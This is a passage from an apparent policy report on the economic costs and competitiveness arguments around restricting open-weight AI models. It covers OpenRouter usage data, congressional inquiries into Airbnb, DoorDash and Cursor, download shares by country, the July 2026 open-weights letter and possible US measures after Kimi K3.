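The pair also estimated the reverse case, which is much closer to a ban on all open weights. They assumed that open models did not exist and that each user switched to the cheapest closed model that scored at least as well. Total spending would have risen by only 1.0% to 3.5%, or $350 million to $1.23 billion a year across the market. Open models brought in about 4.2% of OpenRouter's revenue, so their users would have paid roughly 25% to 85% more. The increase is far smaller than the gap between average prices would suggest, because these users would have moved to cheap closed models, such as Google's Gemini Flash Lite series, rather than average-priced ones.

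This estimate covers only models that customers pay for by the token, so it leaves out fine-tuned models and models that people run on their own machines. It also assumes that closed providers would keep their prices the same after losing their cheapest competitors. Nagle and Yue think open models probably hold those prices down, though they cannot prove it. If closed providers raised prices by 5% after a ban, their existing customers would pay about $1.7 billion more a year, which is above the top of the estimated range. Most of that would be a transfer from customers to AI companies, so the country as a whole would lose less than users would.

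### Usage in 2026

Open models have since become much more popular, at least among OpenRouter's customers. Uren (2026), in the national security site Lawfare, reports that 60% of the tokens American customers sent through OpenRouter in August 2026 went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. Tunguz, an investor, puts the open share at 69.1% in an undated snapshot in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, counting only tokens he could assign to a named open or closed model. The headline of eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* attributes the whole 60% to Chinese models. This conflicts with Uren's account, though both may be describing the same statistic.

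If open models still cost about a sixth as much as closed ones, as they did in a typical week of the 2025 data, 60% of tokens would be only about 19% of spending. A software agent's task also uses five to thirty times as many tokens as a chat, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's Platform Economy Is an AI Deployment Engine*, so a modest number of customers running agents on cheap models can greatly increase those models' share of tokens.

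OpenRouter's customers probably use open models more than the average business does, because they signed up for a service whose main attraction is easy switching between models. But OpenRouter's data omit models that companies download and run on their own servers. Uren notes that the House committees warned that spending data from such services could "drastically understate" the use of Chinese models. The customer mix probably makes the data overstate the use of open models, while the missing downloads make them understate it, and nobody has measured either error.

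The Trump administration is considering a rule that would make American companies publicly disclose which Chinese models they use, according to Reuters' *SpaceX's Cursor weighs phasing out Chinese AI models over geopolitical risk*. Such a rule could provide better data, but for now the best evidence on self-hosted use comes from companies that had to answer questions from Congress.

### Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor

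On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report, *Beijing's AI Playbook*. Their staff had spent seven months collecting documents, written answers and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. The chairmen call the three cases "illustrative, not exhaustive".

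Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarizes about 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Airbnb also uses other models. Its chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company was "relying a lot" on Qwen, but that its new customer service agent used 13 models, according to the Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models*.

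DoorDash told the committees that its engineers had downloaded or tried models from at least six Chinese developers, and that it was making "non-trivial" use of 25 families of Chinese models. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the company counted any family on which it had spent at least $5,000 in computing and serving costs. The 25 families could therefore have cost as little as $125,000 in total to run.

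Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its code editor Cursor, by further training Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the original model. Customers who would not have chosen a Chinese model were using one under an American brand, which is another reason usage statistics by country are unreliable.

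All three companies told the committees that they choose models by performance, cost, speed and flexibility. Airbnb said closed models offered "limited flexibility", while open ones gave it "full flexibility" to tune them to its own data. The committees called cost a "major part" of the appeal. American models could cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones through an API. Uren points out that the committees did not calculate what it costs a company to run an open model itself, as Airbnb does.

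The ratio of 30 is an upper limit. OpenRouter's estimates, which the Council on Foreign Relations cites, put Chinese models at between a fifth and a twentieth of American prices. Savings also vary widely between companies. The start-up Lindy AI said it cut the cost of running its models by 90% when it moved from Anthropic to DeepSeek, according to eWeek. Univa, a South Korean company that processes documents for government departments, said Qwen cut its costs by 30%, according to The Wire China's *Cheap and Open Source Chinese AI Models Are Taking Off* (2025). Both figures are the companies' own claims, and Lindy's covers only model costs, while Univa's seems to cover its costs more broadly.

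Even when a closed model costs many times more than an open one, the difference in dollars can be small. Suppose that each of Airbnb's 250,000 daily summaries takes 5,000 tokens, which is only a guess. At the average prices that Nagle and Yue found in 2025, the work would cost about $105,000 a year with an open model and $850,000 with a closed one. Even at 30 times the open price, it would cost about $3 million a year. A company of Airbnb's size could pay that, but a start-up running the same volume might have to shut down the feature.

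### How easily the companies could switch

DoorDash gave the committees the most useful answer. It said that replacing one Chinese model inside a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could move most of its other uses almost immediately. This answer calls for some caution, because a company under investigation for using Chinese models has good reason to say it could easily stop. The chairmen want Congress to act before dependence grows, so they had reason to stress the difficulty of switching, and they put more weight on the six-month case. Their foreword compares Chinese models with the telephone network equipment that Congress spent $5 billion to remove.

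A company that switches models quickly can still lose money. DoorDash could move a task to another model in an afternoon and then pay ten times as much to run it. Its answer covers only how long the disruption would last, so the continuing loss has to be estimated from the price data.

If DoorDash's 25 model families are equally valuable and one stops working for six months while engineers replace it, the company loses roughly 2% of a year's value, so substitution is 0.98 in the first year. If that family instead accounts for 40% of the total value, the loss is roughly 20% and substitution is 0.8. A rule that gave companies six months' notice would avoid most of this loss, although DoorDash would still have to pay its engineers for the work.

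DoorDash's experience also suggests that hosted models are catching up on cost for some jobs. Quartz (2026) reports that the company's research lab found both Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and Anthropic's Fable 5 better and cheaper than the Anthropic models it had used before. If DoorDash lost Kimi, it would still be better off than a year earlier, as long as Fable stayed on sale. But Fable might not stay on sale, since a US government export order in June led Anthropic to disable it for every customer.

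Cursor has told the committees that it plans to "explore phasing out" Chinese models because of geopolitical risk, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. That wording does not commit Cursor to a date. SpaceX, which completed its purchase of Cursor in August, is developing its own models, Grok, with Cursor's help. Most companies that built a product on Kimi would have to find a replacement outside their own company.

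A company's alternatives also depend on the rule. Under a ban on Chinese weights, it could move to an American or European open model and keep its data, tuning methods and servers. Meta, Nvidia and others make American open models, but Uren judges them not as good as the Chinese ones. Bot Mutiny reports that the best American open model came tenth in the most recent independent ranking the committees reviewed, behind six Chinese ones. The tenth-best open model may be adequate for summarizing a phone call, but it probably isn't good enough for a coding product that competes with Anthropic's and OpenAI's.

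### When access was actually cut

All these estimates rest on what users might do. Two episodes in Europe give some evidence of what happens when people actually lose access to a model, though neither was a ban on open weights.

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy until late April. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), by the Monash University economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, treats the block as a natural experiment, in which an event rather than a researcher separates people into comparable groups. It compares the hourly output of more than 8,000 programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub, in Italy and in other European countries, before and after the block began. Any change that affected programmers everywhere, such as a holiday, would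 show up in both groups and cancel out.

"The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology" found that Italian programmers' output fell by about 50% in the first two business days after Italy blocked ChatGPT in 2023, and then recovered. Google searches and traffic on Tor, a network that hides a user's location, pointed to a sharp rise in the use of tools for getting around the block. The initial drop amounts to one lost working day over the nearly four weeks of the block. If there were no other losses, Italian programmers as a group kept about 95% of their output, but partly by evading the block rather than switching to a lawful alternative.

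Kreitmeir and Raschky found more mixed effects when they studied the block again in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), using daily data on more than 36,000 GitHub users. Without ChatGPT, less experienced programmers in Italy briefly produced more and better code, while experienced ones became less productive on routine tasks. The 50% fall is therefore a weak basis for any forecast, and the average may hide gains for some people and losses for others.

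The block also applied to a hosted service, so it is only an analogy for a ban on open weights. OpenAI could cut off Italian users overnight, which is why their output could drop so suddenly. An open model already on a programmer's computer would have kept working. A ban on open weights would probably cause a slower loss, as companies that obey the law remove their models and stop releasing new ones. ChatGPT was only four months old when Italy blocked it, and programmers now rely on such tools much more.

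Meta's decision to keep some of its models out of the European Union is a closer comparison, because it concerned open weights. In July 2024 Meta announced that it would withhold its upcoming models that handle images as well as text, saying that European regulation was too unpredictable. When it released Llama 3.2 that September, it excluded people living in the EU and companies based there from the licence for the two models that could read images, which had 11 billion and 90 billion parameters. The smaller text-only models remained available. Meta used the same term in the licence for Llama 4 in April 2025, and it applied to the whole family because every model could read images.

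The licence made an exception for people who use a product that contains the models. An American company could build an app on Llama 3.2 and sell it in Paris, but a French company could not build the same app. The restriction therefore fell on European developers, and European consumers lost little. Developers could use other open models that read images, including Alibaba's Qwen2-VL and Pixtral 12B, which the French company Mistral released in the same month as Llama 3.2. They could probably have replaced the Llama models with these for most ordinary uses.

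Nobody appears to have measured the losses from the exclusion. A researcher could compare developers in the EU with those in Britain or Switzerland, as Kreitmeir and Raschky compared Italy with its neighbours, but this would be difficult because EU developers never had the models. Their output did not drop on a particular day, and the loss would consist of products they never built. Most losses from a restriction on new releases would be equally hard to see.

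### Putting the figures into the formula

The cost formula for lawful use starts with the annual value of that use. Suppose that open models receive 19% of spending, as their share of OpenRouter tokens implies, and that the market stays at its 2025 size of $35.1 billion. Users would then pay about $6.7 billion a year for open models. If the work these models do is worth three times what users pay, users gain about $13.4 billion a year after paying for it. The factor of three is an assumption, chosen only for illustration.

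Nagle and Yue's reverse calculation implies that users who lost all open models would pay roughly 25% to 85% more for hosted ones, which corresponds to substitution of 0.88 to 0.58 on the assumptions above. Uren says only that most use of open models involves Chinese ones, so for a ban on Chinese weights alone, this estimate assumes a share of 80%. The table gives the cost of a full year in which nobody may use the banned models, including copies they already have.

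| Models banned | Replacement | Share cut off | Substitution | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All open weights | Hosted models, low estimate | 1.0 | 0.88 | $1.6 billion |
| All open weights | Hosted models, high estimate | 1.0 | 0.58 | $5.6 billion |
| Chinese weights only | Other open models | 0.8 | 0.95 | $0.5 billion |
| Chinese weights only | Hosted models, high estimate | 0.8 | 0.58 | $4.5 billion |

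The 0.95 is a guess in line with DoorDash's claim that it could move most uses at once. The factor of three matters far less than the size of the market, which has grown since 2025. If the work were worth ten times its cost, substitution would be higher, but the dollar losses in the rows for hosted models would stay the same because users would still switch and pay the same extra amount.

A ban on Chinese weights cannot cost an affected user more than a ban on all open weights, because the narrower ban allows every replacement that the wider one does. Whether it costs much less depends on how good the remaining open models are. If they are adequate, the narrower ban costs about a tenth of the highest figure in the table. Otherwise, most users pay for hosted models under either ban.

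The two bans differ most for people who need the weights themselves, and OpenRouter's data miss nearly all of them. No survey known to the committees or the economists measures the value of their private use, so this example uses an invented figure of another $5 billion a year. Under a ban on all open weights, they might recover 10% of that and lose $4.5 billion, which would nearly double the highest estimate. Under a ban on Chinese weights, the 80% of them who use Chinese models could switch to another open model and recover perhaps 90% of the value, so the loss would be $0.4 billion.

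A ban on *publishing* new weights would at first affect much less lawful use than any of these numbers, because users would keep the models they had. The loss would grow as those models fell behind newer hosted ones. If only the United States imposed such a ban, most American users of open models would hardly notice at first, because they already use Chinese models.

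## The competitiveness argument

The losses described so far fall on people and companies that use open models. Opponents of restriction also predict a loss for the whole country that imposes it. They argue that developers around the world will build on another country's models, and that country will gain the influence and the business. American politicians and executives call this "competitiveness", a word that covers at least five different things.

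### Five meanings of competitiveness

Some people use "competitiveness" to mean the revenue that AI developers such as OpenAI earn by selling access to models. Others mean the productivity of firms that use AI, whoever built it. Nvidia and Microsoft have most at stake in sales of chips and cloud services, which grow whenever anybody runs a model on their machines. Diplomats tend to care about influence, including whose technical standards other countries adopt and what models tell their users about politics. Defence officials want stronger AI than their rivals have.

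A restriction can raise one of these and lower another. If Washington stopped American firms from using Chinese weights, American AI developers would gain customers, but those customers would pay more for the same work. The table shows the likely effects on the United States of that ban and of a ban on publishing American weights, assuming other countries carry on as before.

| Meaning | Ban on publishing American weights | Ban on using Chinese weights |
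|---|---|---|
| Developers' revenue | Little change for hosted models | Rises |
| Productivity of adopters | Small loss while Chinese weights remain available | Falls |
| Chip and cloud sales | Fall if users move to models tuned for other chips | Unclear |
| Influence | Falls | Little change abroad |
| Military advantage | Rises only if rivals have no equal model | Little change |

Chip sales under the second ban are unclear because firms would run fewer models on their own chips while hosted providers would buy more.

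### The premises

The usual argument against restriction has four premises:

1. Developers build on weights that they can download.
2. If one country restricts its weights, those developers move to another country's.
3. The move is hard to undo, because tools and skills grow up around the new models.
4. The loss outweighs whatever the restricting country gains by keeping its weights.

The argument needs all four premises. If developers could move back within a few months, for example, a mistaken restriction would do little harm after it was lifted. The fourth premise also depends on what competitiveness means, and people who defend it rarely say which meaning they intend.

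### Whose weights developers use

Plenty of evidence supports the first premise. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, revised November 2026) cites a Hugging Face count of more than 150,000 published derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models alone. A derivative is a model made by modifying another.

Most of this activity involves small models, though. Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models in *The ATOM Report* and found that those with fewer than 10 billion parameters received roughly three-quarters of the downloads. A rule with a size threshold like the one in NTIA's study would exempt nearly all of these small models.

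The best evidence for the second premise is the changing share of downloads that go to each country's models. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (*Economies of Open Intelligence*, 2025) used Hugging Face's internal logs of 2.2 billion downloads between June 2020 and August 2025. They counted one download per user per day and left out rarely used models. They also excluded downloads of models more than a year old, because outdated software keeps fetching those automatically. In the final year, Chinese models took 17.1% of downloads and American ones 15.8%, the first time China had led.

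That lead is narrow, and 57.6% of downloads went to models from unaffiliated individuals and international online groups. Many of them had modified an American or Chinese model, so the result depends on whether downloads are credited to the modifier or to the maker of the original. A table in The Decoder, an AI news site, puts China at 44.2% and the United States at 27.9% for 2025. Its share for individuals is much smaller, probably because it counts modified models under the original maker. The table lists 2.7 billion downloads for China, more than Longpre and colleagues counted for all countries over five years, so it must include many repeat downloads that they removed.

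Lambert and Brand counted only publicly visible downloads of language models. They found that China's cumulative total passed America's in late July 2025 and reached 1.15 billion by March 2026, against 723 million for the United States and 163 million for Europe. Their company, Interconnects AI, campaigns for more American open models, so it has a reason to draw attention to the gap.

| Count | China | United States |
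|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues, all model types, year to August 2025 | 17.1% | 15.8% |
| The Decoder, all model types, 2025 | 44.2% | 27.9% |
| Lambert and Brand, language models, total to March 2026 | 56% | 35% |
| Lambert and Brand, new derivatives, February 2026 | 70% | about 26% |

China leads in each count, but none measures use directly. A company that downloads a model once and serves it to a million customers adds one download, while an automatic software test can add thousands. In February 2026, six small Qwen models were downloaded 32.9 million times, about as many as everything published by six rival developers combined, including OpenAI and Nvidia.

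The move to Chinese models also happened without an American ban on publishing weights. On Arena, a site where people compare answers from two anonymous models, the best Chinese open model overtook the best American one in December 2024. Chinese models overtook American ones in downloads about seven months later. Developers evidently switch when another country offers better weights, so a ban that made American models scarce would probably push more of them to Chinese models. The United States has already lost first place in open models, but a ban would put at risk the quarter to a third of activity that still depends on American models, along with any chance of a recovery.

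### Why OpenAI published gpt-oss

OpenAI tried to start such a recovery on August 5, 2025, days after China took the lead in Lambert and Brand's count. It released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), the larger one nearly matched its hosted o4-mini on reasoning tests and ran on a single 80-gigabyte graphics chip. The smaller one needed only 16 gigabytes of memory, so it could run on a good laptop.

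OpenAI's companion post, *Open weights and AI for all* (2025), gives the strategic reasons, which are mostly about influence. OpenAI wanted allied governments to build on "US-led rails" and "swing states" to have a reason to choose American AI over that of authoritarian countries. It argued that the country with the most widely adopted models sets standards that others follow, and called AI models a form of soft power. It also compared open models to Linux, the free operating system that runs many of the world's servers, because each developer's improvements help the others.

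OpenAI had commercial reasons as well. It kept selling its hosted models and recommended them to developers who wanted built-in tools or a model that handles images. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, describes OpenAI as wanting to stop being on the "wrong side of history" while keeping its most valuable intellectual property to itself.

Before the release, OpenAI tried to make the larger model dangerous by fine-tuning it on biology and hacking data, as an attacker might. The altered versions stayed below OpenAI's threshold for high risk, which informed its decision to publish. So a company that wants the influence open weights bring can still test its models first and withhold any that fail.

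The gpt-oss models quickly won OpenAI a large following, but they didn't restore the American lead in open models. By late May 2026, people had downloaded gpt-oss-120b 37.8 million times, compared with 6.1 million for the next most popular model of similar size. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* took the release as a sign that America might have the smartest open models again in 2026, but the best American open model came tenth in the ranking that the House committees reviewed in November. China's share of new derivatives also kept rising after gpt-oss came out.

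### How long a lead lasts

The third premise, that lost users are hard to win back, does not fit the record well. European models, almost all from Mistral, accounted for 58% of new derivatives in January 2024 and 4% two years later. Meta's Llama family peaked at 44% in August 2024 and fell to 11% by February 2026.

Shares of usage on OpenRouter have changed even faster. Meta went from 37.4% of open-model tokens in January 2025 to zero by August. The Chinese phone maker Xiaomi released a model in December 2025 and had 27.2% the next month. Most companies probably change models less readily than OpenRouter's customers, so derivatives are a better guide to their habits. Llama and Google's Gemma each kept about a tenth of derivatives despite few new releases.

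China's lead may last longer than the earlier ones. Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, across several generations of models. Alibaba also publishes Qwen in many sizes, so a developer who outgrows one version can move to another Qwen model. It is too early to tell whether developers are locked in or Qwen has just had a run of good releases.

Xu and colleagues use a theoretical model to explain how lock-in could arise. An established AI developer sells access to its model to a deployer, a company such as Cursor that adapts models for its own customers. A rival developer appears in the second of two periods. The established developer chooses a fee and a degree of openness, which ranges from good documentation to downloadable weights. Greater openness makes its model cheaper to adapt, so the deployer uses it more, but some of what the developer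 publishes will later help the deployer adapt the rival's model. The deployer also learns the quirks of the first model, which makes it cheaper to stay.

The developer's best strategy depends on how much this learning matters:

- If learning is weak, the developer can't keep the customer at a reasonable cost. It opens up fully, charges a high fee and lets the deployer leave.
- If learning is moderate, it keeps the high fee and publishes less, so that the rival's model is harder to adopt.
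- If learning is strong, it charges a low fee and opens up partly. The experience that the deployer gains will keep it as a paying customer later, which makes the discount worthwhile.

If a government requires full openness, the developer in the third case can no longer keep its customer, so it has no reason to offer a discount. With invented numbers, a deployer that paid a $2 fee and spent $4 on adaptation per unit of work might now pay a $5 fee and spend $3 on adaptation. Its total cost rises from $6 to $8 even though the model is more open, and it builds less. In the second period the deployer gains because the rival's model is easier to adopt. Xu and colleagues call this an "openness trap" when the early loss is larger than the later gain. Outside those conditions, requiring openness does no harm in their economic model and may help.

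The result is about compulsory openness in a single market with no foreign countries, so it is no argument for banning open weights. But it undercuts the claim, sometimes made by supporters of openness, that more openness is always better for the economy. The trap can also disappear when a deployer's experience carries over to other models. Developers can then switch easily, and a country that loses its lead can regain it. Otherwise, compulsory openness can backfire and the country may not regain its lead. DoorDash's answer to Congress about replacing its Chinese models suggests that most experience carries over but some doesn't.

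### Diffusion and invention

The most influential academic support for the fourth premise comes from Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University. He summarized his 2024 book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, in an interview with Wang (2025), *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology*. He argues that the leading countries in past industrial revolutions were those that spread general-purpose technologies, which are useful in nearly every industry, across their whole economies, and not necessarily those that monopolized the newest inventions. He therefore pays particular attention to education and training.

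Ding's theory is a good argument against stopping American firms from using cheap models, including Chinese ones. It is a much weaker argument against a ban on publishing American weights, since a factory in Ohio can run a German or Chinese model and become just as productive. The country shares above are also poor evidence for the theory, because they are based on who made a model rather than who uses it. When Airbnb summarizes support calls with Qwen, the download adds to China's share, but most of the productivity gain goes to an American company.

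In testimony to the Senate Intelligence Committee, Ding (2023) said that his claim concerns economic growth and has less bearing on other ways AI could affect national security. The claim also isn't specific to open weights, since hosted models spread AI through an economy too. Open models do so more cheaply, though, and they reach firms that can't send their data to an outside provider.

He has also argued that China is worse at spreading technology than most people think, according to ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on Chinese technology. Open weights may be helping to change that. *Two Loops* (2026), a research paper for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, describes open models as a cheap way to put AI into China's factories, logistics networks and robots. An American ban on publishing weights would not stop this, because Chinese factories can use Chinese models.

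### The letter of July 24, 2026

In July 2026, American companies jointly made the competitiveness argument to the government. Moonshot AI had just released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones, and parts of the Trump administration were considering restrictions on Chinese models. On July 24, a group of 25 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Palantir, published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared it in his first post on X (Lichtenberg, 2026).

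The signers argue that the country should judge its AI leadership by how far AI spreads into "every sector" rather than by one leading model. This is close to Ding's view, and the factories, hospitals and farms they mention fit the productivity meaning of competitiveness. Their warning that premature restrictions could "drive innovation overseas" is about developers. They concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but the letter contains no figures, so readers cannot use it to compare those risks with the benefits.

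The list of signers grew from 77 organizations three days after publication, as counted by the marketing news site PPC Land, to 235 by August 2, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Meta signed early, and Google and OpenAI joined over the first weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Anthropic never signed. Microsoft's August copy lists DoorDash, which was then answering the House committees' questions about its Chinese models. It also lists Mistral, SAP, Siemens and Nokia, European companies that have no obvious stake in American leadership but would clearly benefit from free models.

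Most signers would profit from the policy they asked for. Nvidia sells more chips when thousands of companies run their own models than when a few large providers run them for everyone. Microsoft's cloud business gains from both open and closed models. Cheap substitutes threaten OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell access to models that only they hold, and the threat came as both were preparing to sell shares to the public. Two days before the letter, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open models. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, described the scrutiny that such warnings invite as a route to rules that protect the largest companies from competitors.

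Commercial interest doesn't explain every signature. OpenAI signed within days of giving those warnings, although its spokesperson had already said that Chinese progress was "not an argument against openness". Amazon also signed. State of AI's *Everyone Signed the Open-Weights Letter Except Anthropic* (2026) describes it as Anthropic's largest investor, but Amazon also runs a huge cloud business. Signing required little of these companies, because the letter asks the government to avoid premature restrictions and doesn't commit signers to publishing anything.

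### Anthropic's position

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered in a statement on July 27 that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He agreed with the signers that open weights widen access, strengthen competition at least for some uses and give customers more control. He rejected their claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers, citing biology as a case where he expects attackers to benefit more.

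Amodei sees competitiveness mainly in military terms. His chief fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it to gain permanent military superiority or repress its own people. He argues that this danger does not depend on whether model weights are public, because the most dangerous model might be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services. A ban on American firms using Chinese weights would therefore not address the threat. It would also do little to prevent cyberattacks or biological attacks, since the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He acknowledges that the ban would shield American AI companies from competition and denies that this was ever his aim.

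Amodei asked for three other measures: tighter controls on selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, action against large-scale distillation (training one model on the outputs of another), and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The tests could still restrict open weights a good deal. Since a developer can't fix or monitor an open model after release, the same test may well stop more open models than closed ones. He adds that testing would have to be global to work, with the Chinese government taking part. Otherwise, American open developers would have to pass tests that their Chinese competitors would not.

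Anthropic had made a related argument in June against the export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, saying that the capability that prompted the order was widely available from other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The Next Web points out that the signers of the July letter rely on the same reasoning: a restriction takes a capability away only from people who follow the rules.

### What a country gains by keeping its weights

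Supporters of restriction can point first to revenue. Closed models earned nearly all the money spent through OpenRouter in the summer of 2025, and most of the leading ones are American. Even if American developers had lost all their income from open models that year, the industry's revenue would have barely changed. This argument is weaker in 2026, because open models now handle far more of the traffic, and cheap Chinese models put pressure on American prices that a ban on publishing American weights would not remove.

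A lead in open weights may not bring lasting income either. Meta had the world's most popular open models for about a year, but in April 2026 it released its new model, Muse Spark, through its apps and an API without publishing the weights. Alibaba earns money by hosting Qwen on its cloud service, but any competitor can host the same files. Companies that sell chips and computing power have the surest earnings. Nvidia gets paid even when an American firm runs a Chinese model on Nvidia hardware. This helps explain why Nvidia leads the campaign for open weights and the labs mostly don't.

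Another reply is that Chinese prices are artificially low. American officials accuse Chinese developers of distilling American models, which is much cheaper than training from scratch, and then releasing subsidized versions to take Western customers. Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, has called this a form of intellectual property theft. If the accusation is right, China's lead reflects American research and Chinese state money as well as Chinese skill, and it might shrink if Chinese developers lost access to either the research or the money. Axios notes that nobody has yet substantiated the claim.

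Subsidies could explain why a developer gives away weights that cost millions to make. They are a weaker explanation for the low price of running those weights, because American hosts pay for their own chips and electricity and still charge less than the providers of closed models. Distillation is a reason to protect the outputs of hosted American models, but a ban on publishing American weights would not prevent it. Supporters of open models worry that treating distillation as theft will lead to restrictions on models that developers built independently.

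The strongest reply is that a rival's army can download published weights too, so a country that publishes its best model gives up whatever military advantage that model provided. How much it gives up depends on what the rival already has. The best Chinese open models are stronger than the best American ones, so withholding an American model of gpt-oss's class would deny China's army almost nothing and would give up some American influence over what developers elsewhere build on. Withholding the weights of the strongest American hosted models would deny China's army more, because those models are still ahead of anything that China is known to have published. But American companies already keep those weights private for commercial reasons, so a rule against publishing them would change little unless one of the companies decided to release them.

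## Who bears the cost when weights are restricted

A government can restrict the weights that its own developers publish or the use of foreign weights at home. If it restricts its own developers, they lose users abroad and foreigners lose access to the next model. If it restricts foreign weights, domestic companies have to pay for a replacement, while the foreign developer keeps its customers everywhere else. Countries that train no leading models can be harmed by either policy without having a say in it.

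In 2026 American officials debated keeping Chinese model weights out of the United States, while Chinese officials debated whether to let them leave China. The consultancy Trivium described this as "squeezing from opposite ends of the pipeline" in the Trivium China Podcast episode *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments*.

### The American options after Kimi K3

Officials in Washington spent the year before Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 looking for ways to limit Chinese models. In 2025 the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese developers to its Entity List, which bars American firms from exporting to listed foreign organizations without a licence, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI*. It also drafted rules under its powers over technology supply chains. The White House considered an order allowing American companies to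 host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for a breach, and two security offices considered a public warning. Officials who opposed heavy regulation of AI stopped all of these plans.

Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on July 16, 2026, revived them. Moonshot published the weights on July 27. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters and costs much less than comparable American models, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026). Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions the same day. Moonshot denied the accusation. Nathan Lambert, who tracks open models, judged from the release dates that Fable 5 probably played no part in K3's training. British and American government testers found K3's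 hacking ability well below that of other leading models, as Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* reports, so K3 itself gave officials little reason to act on security grounds.

Officials nevertheless discussed sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the developers, according to New York Times reporting summarized in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. They also discussed which models federal agencies should be allowed to use. The table gives the likely effects of these ideas and those from 2025.

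| Measure | Who would probably pay most | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | The Chinese developer, which loses American supplies | Downloading published weights |
| Sanctions | American firms that pay or contract with the developer | Copies that users already hold |
| Ban on cloud companies' dealings | Small firms that rent their computers | Companies with their own servers |
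| Hosting only with liability | Cloud companies, then their customers through prices | Companies with their own servers |
| Procurement rules | Federal contractors | Everyone who sells nothing to the government |
| Security advisory | Cautious firms, such as banks | Anyone who ignores it |

The case of Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, suggests that an Entity List designation doesn't cut off American access to a company's models, although Axios' source said it effectively would without a licence. Z.ai is already on the list, but Hugging Face ran its GLM-5.2 model in July, and Z.ai sells its models through Amazon's cloud service. The list controls what Americans send to a company, and people who download a model aren't sending anything. *Regulate, Don't Ban* calls the idea of applying export controls to imports "puzzling".

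A listing could still matter for K3. Under Moonshot's licence, any company that sells access to models as a service and has more than $20 million in annual revenue must first sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. An American cloud company would probably hesitate to sign one with a blacklisted firm.

### Who could get round a ban

Even some supporters of tougher measures expect a rushed ban to fail. *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a Just Security article by a former State Department official, calls for Washington to restrict Chinese models after testing them, but notes that nobody can recall weights already on a company's server. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests in Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens* that an outright ban might also violate the First Amendment because the models are freely available online.

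The recall problem matters little if the government only wants American companies to stop depending on China, because most of those companies would delete the files. But it defeats a ban meant to stop hackers.

South Korea's foreign, trade and defence ministries blocked DeepSeek on their computers in February 2025 because they feared leaks. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker breached several of the country's largest banks and other financial firms using an open-source Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model, according to a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China. The ministries' block wasn't meant to prevent such an attack, and a wider ban on lawful use wouldn't have prevented it.

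*Test, Standardize, Restrict* describes two precedents for a narrower ban. In June 2024 the Commerce Department barred the products of Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, because Russian law could force it to help the intelligence services. In January 2025 it barred a whole category, technology for internet-connected cars from suppliers under Chinese or Russian jurisdiction. Either approach could stop American firms from hosting Chinese models. A rule against one developer would be cheaper to obey but easier to evade, since users could switch to another Chinese developer. A rule against the whole category would prevent that, but American customers would lose the cheapest replacements.

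The administration did neither. After objections from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Meta and others, it turned to making American models more competitive, the New York Times reported. Industry officials expected no hard measures before Xi Jinping's visit in September.

### What Washington did instead

In August the White House agreed on a framework under which companies may voluntarily submit closed models for government review before release. The framework states that nothing in it restricts open models after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former adviser to President Biden, thought this could help Chinese open developers. Any such help is probably small, because American companies can decline the review.

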